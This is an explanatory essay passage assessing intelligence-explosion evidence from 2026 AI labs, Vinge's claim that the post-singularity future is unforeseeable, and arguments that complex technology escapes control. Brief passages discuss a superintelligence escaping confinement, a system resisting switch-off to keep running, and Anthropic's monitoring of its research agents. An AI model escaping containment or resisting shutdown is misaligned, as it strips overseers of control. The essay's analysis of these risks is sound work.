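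The index has some obvious weaknesses. One is that Claude helped assess its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic staff drew about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records, Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation on a six-level scale. No kind of task reached the top level, where AI works with no human involvement. Another weakness is that the share of tasks is a poor measure of importance, since the tasks still done by humans may determine how fast the rest can go.

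An outside check came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement, a combined index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including all other developers' models lowered this to 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

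Readers can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's statement that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

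The gains are smaller on measures closer to what the argument depends on: eight times the code, perhaps four times the output per person, and twice the pace of progress. One would expect this from Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports one example, in which human code review has become a bottleneck.

Anthropic and Redwood Research already disagreed in the spring about how much a faster workforce speeds up overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the requirement far lower, at about a fivefold speed-up of the researchers' work. METR's estimate fits Redwood's figure better, although some of the doubled pace had other causes and the models had improved in the meantime.

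Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are another possible explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that the best explanation was the arrival of these models, which improved two to three times as fast as the older kind. A new method can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes more than a year of them, and they explain the later speed-up less well.

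A doubled pace would not show that r is greater than 1, even if AI caused all of it, because handing work from people to faster machines speeds up research at any value of r. The test is what happens after the handover, when further gains come only from the machines' own improvement. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates these two sources of speedup by splitting the loop into three links: better AI does more research work, more work adds up to more research, and more research makes better AI.

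Davidson, who has worked on this model for years, found the first link much stronger than he had expected. He learned less about the second. A doubled pace without a visible shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but chips could still become the limit later. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales than a fixed stock of chips allows. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but calls an explosion after it "far from inevitable".

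Anthropic's safety rules contain a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic stated in a November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

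Some academics distrust the whole discussion because the companies that announce self-improvement also sell the product. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote in June that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". This commercial interest is a fair reason to discount Anthropic's code statistics. It is a weaker reason to discount METR's work, since METR took no payment for it, though it depended on Anthropic for data.

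### Whether research needs ideas that machines lack

Good assumed that designing machines is one of the many skills an ultraintelligent machine would have. Real systems are more uneven in their skills. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results on research judgment are more mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step instead. The best model's suggestion was better than the human choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researchers had chosen well, its suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time.

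Because of this unevenness, the loop could start earlier than Good's definition implies, as a machine does not have to surpass people at everything to start it. But if the machine lacks even one skill that research requires, that gap holds back the rest of the work.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that software as intelligent as people would require a scientific understanding of human thought. They described a "complexity brake", in which this understanding gets harder to extend as it grows because each discovery brings new special cases and calls for more complicated theories. Ray Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot be hopelessly complicated, because the whole human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes.

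AI then progressed by a route that neither side had emphasized. Engineers trained very large networks on huge amounts of text, without understanding the brain and with little understanding of the networks. Allen and Greaves were wrong that the theory of the mind had to come first. The rest of their brake argument is that each advance takes more effort than the one before, which r already measures.

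Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a newer version of the objection in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He grants that AI systems now improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding agent's software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model inside it. But he argues that a set of improved parts is not a self-sustaining process. Biologists have made many components of living cells in the laboratory, but after seventy years they still can't assemble a living system from plain chemicals, partly because reactions that work in isolation may fail when combined.

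The comparison with origin-of-life research is less damaging to the argument than it looks. Those researchers have to start a process that does not yet exist in their flasks, whereas AI companies already have a working process for improving AI. It consists of people, programs and computers, and the companies are replacing the people one task at a time. The argument also does not require removing everyone from the process. A laboratory where a few humans chose the directions could still speed up from one year to the next, as long as their decisions did not become the bottleneck.

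Klainerman's better point is that today's systems optimize towards goals that people set, whereas the great changes in science brought new concepts that replaced the framework in which the old goals made sense. "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" he asks. One could answer that nobody gave Einstein a gradient either, and that evolution, which shaped his brain, optimized only for survival and reproduction. Klainerman would probably not accept this, since he believes that the mind explores a reality beyond the physical world. Readers who don't share that belief have less reason to think that machines can never form new concepts, but this answer gives them no reason to think that machines soon will.

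The companies argue instead that AI research rarely needs radical new ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *When AI builds itself*, makes this case in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He agrees that AI cannot yet invent such ideas, but says that ideas like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat, and he thinks AI is already good at much of that work. If Clark is right, AI can keep improving AI without radical new ideas until the current approach is exhausted. Progress might then stall until people find a new approach. Anthropic considers such a stall possible but unlikely, because none of the trends it measures has slowed so far.

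AI's hardest test in 2026 was in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had used as many as 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October, it released hundreds of manuscripts with results across mathematics, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. These results contradict the claim that AI can only rearrange known solutions to modest problems.

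Klainerman's claim was narrower, and he doesn't deny that AI proves important theorems. He contrasts two 19th-century mathematicians. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory that changed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI does Abel's kind of work because the question in such work is already clear and the methods already exist. To refute him, AI would have to produce a theory that mathematicians adopted because it explained things, not only proofs. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to produce insightful definitions and conjectures within a few years, but Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible.

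Klainerman may have conceded more to the argument for an intelligence explosion than he intended. He writes that AI does best on well-defined tasks with verified results to build on. Much AI research fits that description, because the goal is often a number that a computer can check, such as a lower error, a faster program or a higher score. In one experiment, Anthropic's AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. However, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

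### What researchers expect

Clark puts the chance that AI research will be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, by which he means that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor. Much of his evidence comes from benchmarks on which AI systems went from failing almost every task to solving nearly all of them in about two years. In one test that is not yet solved, AI systems train small language models to do better at particular tasks. In the spring of 2026 the best systems scored between 25 and 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the versions made by human experts. Clark's forecast is about automation and does not depend on any value of r, so it would still be correct if AI research were fully automated in 2028 and AI then improved slowly.

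Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had a similar target, a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. At that time, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. As recently as August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* had said that AI could match people at months-long research projects "in under a decade". Specialists have recently underestimated the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

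In an older, wider survey, published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked authors at two leading machine-learning conferences about the argument itself. They described a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, once AI does nearly all research and development. Of those who answered, 29 percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent thought the chances were about even, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. They answered before modern language models existed, so the result is better evidence of what the field used to think than of whether the argument is right.

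### Why a fast rise does not by itself mean lost control

Good raises control only at the end of his argument, after the first four steps, as a condition that the machine has to meet. Anthropic likewise treats loss of control as one possible result of full self-improvement. Its models might instead find better safety methods than people have, or be wise enough to halt their own development.

The argument that a fast rise leads to loss of control needs a further premise about what the machines will do or what people will fail to notice. Clark offers one. Suppose a method for giving an AI the intended goals is 99.9 percent accurate, and each generation of AI builds the next. Accuracy would fall to about 95 percent after 50 generations and about 61 percent after 500. The calculation assumes that errors accumulate and that nobody corrects them. The result also doesn't depend on speed, so 500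 generations spread over a thousand years would end just as badly as 500 in a single year.

Speed matters because it leaves less time to correct mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering. Each week, IT之家 reports, its monitoring systems flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for a closer look and passed about 50 of them on to a person.

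## The claim that the future beyond some point cannot be foreseen

A fast rise in machine intelligence would leave people less time to see what was coming. Vernor Vinge made a stronger claim: beyond a certain point they could not see it at all. Set out in steps, his argument runs like this:

1. People foresee what others will do by modelling them, which means working out in their own heads what those others would think.
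2. Nobody can model a mind far above their own.
3. After some point, such minds will decide most of what happens.
4. So people today cannot foresee what happens after that point.

Step 3 requires an intelligence explosion or something like it. Steps 1 and 2 are about prediction, and Vinge's evidence for them came largely from writing science fiction.

### The story that nobody could write

One of Vinge's first published stories, "Bookworm, Run!", is about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence. Vinge never wrote the important sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he once tried something similar and sent it to the magazine editor John Campbell. *Vinge law*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account of Campbell's reply, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman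 characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

By 1983 Vinge thought the problem affected whole imagined worlds. In the *Omni* piece, quoted in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the magazine version of his NASA paper, describes writers running into "an opaque wall across the future".

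This evidence is weaker than it looks, because writing fiction requires more detail than making a forecast. A novelist who plays chess badly can write that a character won the tournament, but cannot invent the winning games. A Strange Horizons reviewer noticed the same gap in a Peter Watts novel in which superior beings have supposedly made science and reason obsolete. To be convinced, readers would need to see more of how those beings think, and no human author can show them that.

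Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) disputes Campbell's verdict, pointing out that science fiction writers have long tried to portray superhumanly intelligent characters. But with no real superhuman for comparison, nobody can tell whether any of them succeeded.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind thinks like a person, only faster. Fiction writers can portray this kind, since a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the writer months. A "strongly" superhuman mind would think in a qualitatively different way. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Step 2 is plausible only for the strong kind, because people could in principle follow the reasoning of a mind that was only faster, though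 perhaps too late for it to be useful.

### What Vinge gave up

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea, and most of the critics disputed the claim of unknowability. Hanson denied that each level of intelligence is incomprehensible to the level below it. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and they have theories about minds in general. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept the strong claim as an intuition and defended a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

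The animal comparisons don't clearly favour him either. In the email discussion that followed, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and that lice and cockroaches live successfully among people. Insects don't know what people are thinking, but their instincts are a crude model of human behaviour that gets a few important things right. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds. But insects acquired those instincts through natural selection, over countless deaths, and the instincts did not prepare them for insecticide.

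The milder claim is hard to reject, but it doesn't imply that the future beyond some point can't be foreseen. Hanson complained in the same discussion that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

### What unpredictability does not include

A change can be unforeseeable without being fast, uncontrollable, bad or irreversible. *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025), for example, conflates several of these ideas.

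Speed is the easiest property to separate from unpredictability. Astronomers can calculate the path of a total solar eclipse centuries ahead, even though the Moon's shadow crosses the ground faster than sound. Languages change slowly, yet nobody in the year 1000 could have predicted modern English.

Unforeseeable events are not always harmful, either. Weather forecasts for a particular day are of little use more than about two weeks ahead, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere keep growing. Errors also grow quickly in pinball. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown about 240 million times and is as large as the disks that the ball bounces off. Neither case involves a superior mind, and neither prevents planning. A builder in Oslo doesn't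 know whether it will snow on a given day in January, but knows to build a roof that can bear snow.

Irreversible changes can be perfectly predictable, like burning a letter. Share prices are unpredictable, and they often fall and recover.

Prediction and control are connected, but it is possible to predict an event without being able to control it. On 6 October 2008, astronomers discovered an asteroid a few metres across. Within hours they had calculated that it would strike the atmosphere over northern Sudan early the next morning. It did so almost exactly as predicted, and they could do nothing to stop it.

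Conversely, people can control a machine without being able to predict it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that Deep Blue's engineers had to give up naming its moves in advance. They could still stop the program whenever they liked, and they adjusted it between games.

A controller needs reliable forecasts of what will follow from its actions, but only for the few results that matter. The owner of a thermostat may have no idea how cold tomorrow will be, but knows that setting the dial to 20 degrees will keep the room at about 20. Unpredictability threatens control when engineers can no longer make these conditional forecasts, for example when they don't know what will happen if they try to switch a system off. A system cleverer than its engineers could cause this if it were determined to keep running, but an equally clever system without that aim might still stop when told to, even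 if it often surprised them in other ways.

### Foreseeing the result without the moves

If nobody can foresee anything about the world after the singularity, then people can call a disaster or a paradise possible, but they have no grounds for calling either one likely.

Vinge himself did not keep to the strong claim, since he confidently forecast what a superhuman mind would achieve. He argued that locking one up would not work, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would find a way out within a few years of its own time, which would be a few minutes for the jailers.

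Vinge could defend it by saying that he predicted the escape, not how it would happen. Results are sometimes easier to foresee than the steps that lead to them. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose position is hard to predict an hour into the journey but easy to predict after five hours, when she will be at her destination.

In the standard example, a chess grandmaster plays a novice. A spectator who plays no better than the novice cannot predict the grandmaster's next move but knows who will win. On the usual rating scale, a gap of 1,400 points gives the stronger player odds of about 3,000 to one. As the gap widens, the result becomes easier to predict even though the moves become harder to guess.

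*Vingean uncertainty*, another LessWrong article, makes the point with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. It picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that a human opponent would assign to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. The opponent therefore has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but very different expectations about how the game will go. A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while a strange move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the opponent missed.

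A reader in the thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins behave in the same way, since nobody can predict a single toss but about half of a large number of tosses will be heads. Another reader, commenting on the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, had already explained the difference by comparing chess with pinball. Knowing the odds of every bounce is enough to work out where the ball ends up, but to work out who wins a game played by Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, one has to know that he is trying to win as well as the odds of each move.

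In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presented the unpredictability of superintelligence as an impossibility result, and the website Mind Matters (2019) published the proof. It extends the reasoning about Deep Blue to superintelligence in general, arguing that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions would be just as intelligent, which is impossible by definition. But this shows only that nobody can predict all of its decisions, which would be true even if just one of them were unpredictable. The same text accepts that outcomes may be predictable where actions are not.

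It also suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence. This cannot be right in general, because in noughts and crosses a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a child who knew the game.

The grandmaster example works because everyone can infer from the rules of chess what the players want. But a grandmaster teaching a daughter to play may want to lose narrowly, and a spectator who doesn't know this will confidently predict the wrong result. Skill makes players likely to get what they want, but a spectator can't tell from their skill what that is.

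Some prediction is possible even when the goals are unknown. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine. From its superconducting cables, they could infer that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose, so one might expect a powerful AI with unknown goals to acquire a lot of it, but that doesn't settle how much it would take or what would happen to the people who were using it. The laws of physics also rule out some things, such as faster-than-light signals, and Bostrom counts ruling out even one scenario as a degree of predictability.

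These limited forecasts don't imply extinction or universal abundance without a further premise about what goals the machines will have, and most of the disagreement is about that premise. If designers could reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intended, people could foresee much of the outcome even though its individual moves would remain obscure.

The example also assumes that one player is much stronger than the other. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played 144 games in their five world championship matches. Kasparov won 21, Karpov won 19 and the rest were draws. Spectators could not foresee the moves or the winner. A world with several superhuman systems of similar strength and conflicting goals might be similarly unpredictable, even if everyone knew those goals.

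### A horizon that moves

In 1982 Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference. The roboticist Hans Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the word, because the change would look smooth to anyone taking part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Vinge told the story in a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge still believed there was a point beyond which the future could not be foreseen, but granted that this might not matter if people became more intelligent on the way there.

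The prediction horizon is more like the horizon at sea, which depends on where the observer is and recedes as the ship sails towards it, than a black hole's event horizon, which is in the same place for everyone. In a small example from the game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Within a few years, professionals had studied the style of Go programs and adopted much of it.

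A claim that the future is unforeseeable has to specify for whom and from what date. People in 2029 can foresee much of the world of 2030, even if people in 1993 could not. But getting closer to the future helps only those who can keep up with the changes. Vinge thought the whole transition could conceivably take about a hundred hours, which would leave nobody time to learn anything. He also worried about a slower version in which one part of society absorbed the changes and diverged from the rest.

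### Caution or indifference

If literally nothing can be known about the future beyond some point, nobody can know whether building superintelligence quickly, slowly or never would lead to a better result after that point. The choice would have to be based on earlier effects alone. Bostrom raised this difficulty in the 1998 exchange, arguing that people who believed the future after the singularity was totally unpredictable would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

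Many people conclude that we should stop simply because nobody knows what will happen. They may be assuming that most possible futures would be bad for humans, much as most random changes to a working watch would break it. That could well be true, but it is a prediction about the same future they say nobody can foresee.

A better argument for caution combines uncertainty with irreversibility. Suppose a bet is equally likely to gain or lose 100 and cannot be cancelled once made. On average it is worth nothing. If waiting a year costs 5 but reveals the result in advance, waiting is worth 45 on average, because the bettor would take the bet only if it was going to win. The advantage disappears if the bet can be cancelled at no cost or if waiting reveals nothing. The argument therefore supports approaching slowly, and it depends on people being able to see further ahead as they get closer.

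Some writers prefer to give up forecasting and rely on adaptability. Bostrom discusses a paper in which Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz call predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future and recommend learning from experience and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, which is itself a prediction. Vinge's strong claim rules out that prediction, so anyone who accepts the claim cannot rely on adaptability either.

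Vinge still speculated about superhuman minds. He wrote that if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

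## The claim that technology grows too complex to control

Vinge thought people would be unable to foresee the future because of minds far more intelligent than their own. According to an older argument, even ordinary machines and institutions can become so numerous and closely connected that nobody can direct them any longer. Five writers between 1863 and 1977 did much to shape this idea, but they disagree about what has escaped control.

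### What each writer thought was out of control

In June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who had been reading Darwin, under the name "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* describes machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would probably live quite comfortably, since machines would depend on them for repairs and reproduction. In this argument, people lose control of the overall direction of technology even though they choose each improvement.

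Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. He wrote that anyone who thought this impossible had proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Though a good joke, this is a bad argument, because people in 1863 could still have given up any particular machine, even if they could no more have given up all machines at once than all crops.

Nine years later, in his novel *Erewhon*, Butler imagined a country that had followed this advice and destroyed every machine in use for less than 271 years. A second philosopher in the novel argues the opposite case, that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, so a man with a spade has a longer forearm. Butler took this argument from another of his newspaper articles.

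Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* at the end of his lecture *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), given to a Manchester discussion group called the '51 Society. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He meant that the machines themselves would take control, because they would outthink people. Complexity plays almost no part in his reasoning, which is closer to Good's than to Butler's.

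Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried that people might understand their machines too late to control them, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built. But they might do so only after it had finished its task, so that "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

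Wiener compared this to ataxia. Unlike a paralysed patient, a patient with ataxia has sound muscles, but falls over because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. Likewise, a controller can have a working off switch and not know when to use it, even if the machine is no cleverer than they are. His business example is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

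Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. Arthur Samuel, who had written it at IBM, replied in *Science* that a computer does only what people have instructed it to do. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky saw that this reply was flawed, because a programmer can write every instruction and still not know what will follow from them.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, made the broadest claim. He used the word *technique* for every method that people adopt for its efficiency, in administration, propaganda or sport as much as in engineering. In *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964; first published in French in 1954), he concluded of this technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". He thought society does not control its choices, because the most efficient method wins and choosing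 is a formality. Pope Francis later criticized a similar "technocratic paradigm".

In his closing chapter, Ellul justifies the pessimism by arguing that every proposed remedy is more technique. If engineers build thinking machines to help people cope with a technical environment, the machines become part of that environment. Planners who try to set new human goals for technology have to turn the goals into measurable needs and drop whatever they cannot measure.

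This reasoning depends heavily on how Ellul defines technique. If technique includes every efficient method in every field, then any competent attempt to limit it is also technique, and no evidence could count against him. His forecasts are easier to test. He repeated scientists' predictions for the year 2000, in which governments would forbid natural reproduction and breed from the "highest human types" by artificial insemination. Doctors already knew how to perform the insemination, but no country adopted the scheme, largely because people found it repellent, so societies do sometimes reject a technique that works. Ellul may not have meant his verdict as fatalism. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it unjust to describe him as a doomsayer, since his other writings offer a message of freedom and hope.

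Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, gave the thesis its usual name, "autonomous technology". In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) called the idea that technology follows its own course "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asked why so many sensible people had held it. He thought that large systems of equipment, routines and organizations are out of control because people end up adjusting their goals to suit the systems, not because machines have wills. He called this adjustment "reverse adaptation". For example, a power company might promote electric heating to keep an oversized power station busy.

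### The argument step by step

None of the five set out the complexity argument in full, but their successors usually mean something like this:

1. Technical systems keep gaining parts and links between the parts.
2. Beyond some size, nobody understands the whole.
3. Nobody can control what nobody understands.
4. Society depends on these systems too much to stop them.
5. So people lose control of them and cannot get it back.

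Simple arithmetic supports step 1. As a system grows, the number of pairs of parts that might go wrong together rises much faster than the number of parts. Among n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 parts can interact in 45 pairs and 1,000 parts in 499,500.

For step 2, Winner distinguishes *manifest* complexity, the visible array of specialized jobs and their connections, from *concealed* complexity, which engineers have built into electronic devices. A clerk who once handled each stage of a payment now sees only the result. Winner measures ignorance by how much of the available knowledge a person lacks. By that measure, ignorance can grow even if everyone learns more each year, because the available knowledge grows faster. But greater ignorance in this sense doesn't imply less control. A physician in 1800 could master a far larger share of medicine than one today but cured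 far fewer patients.

Step 4 repeats Butler's unjustified move from a claim about machines as a whole to a claim about each machine, although the claim is nearly true of a few systems, such as the electricity grid. Step 3 is the crucial one, and the best-known attempt to make it precise came from the study of accidents.

### Normal accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Another instrument appeared to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. Nobody shut a backup valve for more than two hours, and about half the reactor core melted.

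The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this case in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The operators' actions made sense given what they could see, and the accident came from the way several small faults combined. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he argued that two properties of a system make them inevitable, even if they are rare. One is *interactive complexity*, where parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The other is *tight coupling*, where one event follows another so quickly and rigidly that operators have no time to work out what is happening.

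| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly predictable interactions** | Most factories, post offices | Dams, railways |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities, research laboratories | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |

Perrow thought systems make contradictory demands on their operators when their parts interact in unexpected ways and they are also tightly coupled, so that they can fail quickly. Complex interactions call for operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict obedience to a prepared procedure. Universities and dams each have only one of these properties, since a university can usually take a week to sort out unexpected interactions and a dam fails in ways that engineers know. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because each one is a new part with new interactions.

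### The crash of 6 May 2010

Perrow's terms suit electronic stock markets well. American share prices were already falling over fears about Greek debt on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when a mutual fund company decided to protect its holdings by selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large companies. At 2:32 the company started a program that sold the contracts automatically, matching its sales to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

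That rule made sense only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then started reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Buyers who wanted to keep the contracts had almost disappeared, and the price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

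At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to act when the next trades would set off a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling by the same rule until 2:51, even as the price rose.

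The pause covered only the futures. Individual shares kept falling because many automated trading firms had switched off their systems when prices stopped making sense. For some shares, the only offers left were placeholders that dealers had posted to satisfy a rule and never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, below the previous day's close. Most prices had recovered by three o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below their levels before the plunge.

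The crash supports step 2 of the argument. Nobody understood the market that afternoon, and American regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. In 2015 prosecutors alleged another cause when they charged a London trader with placing large fake orders that day. He pleaded guilty to manipulation, but researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

The episode counts against step 3. The exchange stopped the fall in futures without knowing what had caused it. Its engineers only needed to know that a falling market with few buyers may recover after a brief pause, and they knew that in advance. The episode fits Wiener's view better than Ellul's. People were too slow to intervene, so the effective correction had to come from another machine, whose limits people had set beforehand. The cancelled trades show a slower kind of control, since a stock exchange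 can undo a sale the next day.

Perrow's warning about safety devices also proved right. After the crash, regulators extended automatic pauses to individual shares. On 24 August 2015, during another sharp fall, the new rules triggered almost 1,300 trading halts. Many of these were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price the funds while some of the shares in them were halted.

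### Controlling what nobody fully understands

Engineers routinely divide a system into modules so that no one has to understand all of it. Someone who uses a module has to know what it does, but not how it works. If the 1,000 parts from the earlier example form 100 modules of ten, there are 45 pairs of parts to check inside each module and 4,950 pairs of modules. That makes 9,450 pairs in all, less than 2 percent of the original number. This method, called abstraction, fails when modules affect one another outside their planned connections, as they did at Three Mile Island.

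Commercial aviation is the strongest example of success in controlling a complex technology. Airliners have gained computers, sensors and millions of lines of software, and no engineer understands every part of a modern one. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Flying became roughly 39 times safer as it grew more complex, although Perrow had put aircraft in the same corner of his table as nuclear plants.

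Institutions did much of this work. Investigators recover flight recorders and publish what they find, manufacturers test parts until they break, and pilots can often report their own mistakes without punishment. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley found similar habits on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control. On a carrier, orders come from the top in quiet periods, but when the pace rises, authority passes to whoever is closest to the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. So an organization can meet both of Perrow's demands at different times.

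The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how control of a complex technology can fail. New software pushed the nose of the plane down because of false readings from a single sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. The pilots lost control of both aircraft, but regulators were still able to ground the fleet worldwide within days of the second crash.

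Winner had anticipated the objection, noting that passengers can fly without understanding how an airline works. He replied that such people are passive consumers, with no say in the design or purpose of the systems they use. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection, because engineers and regulators could control aviation very well even if most people do not.

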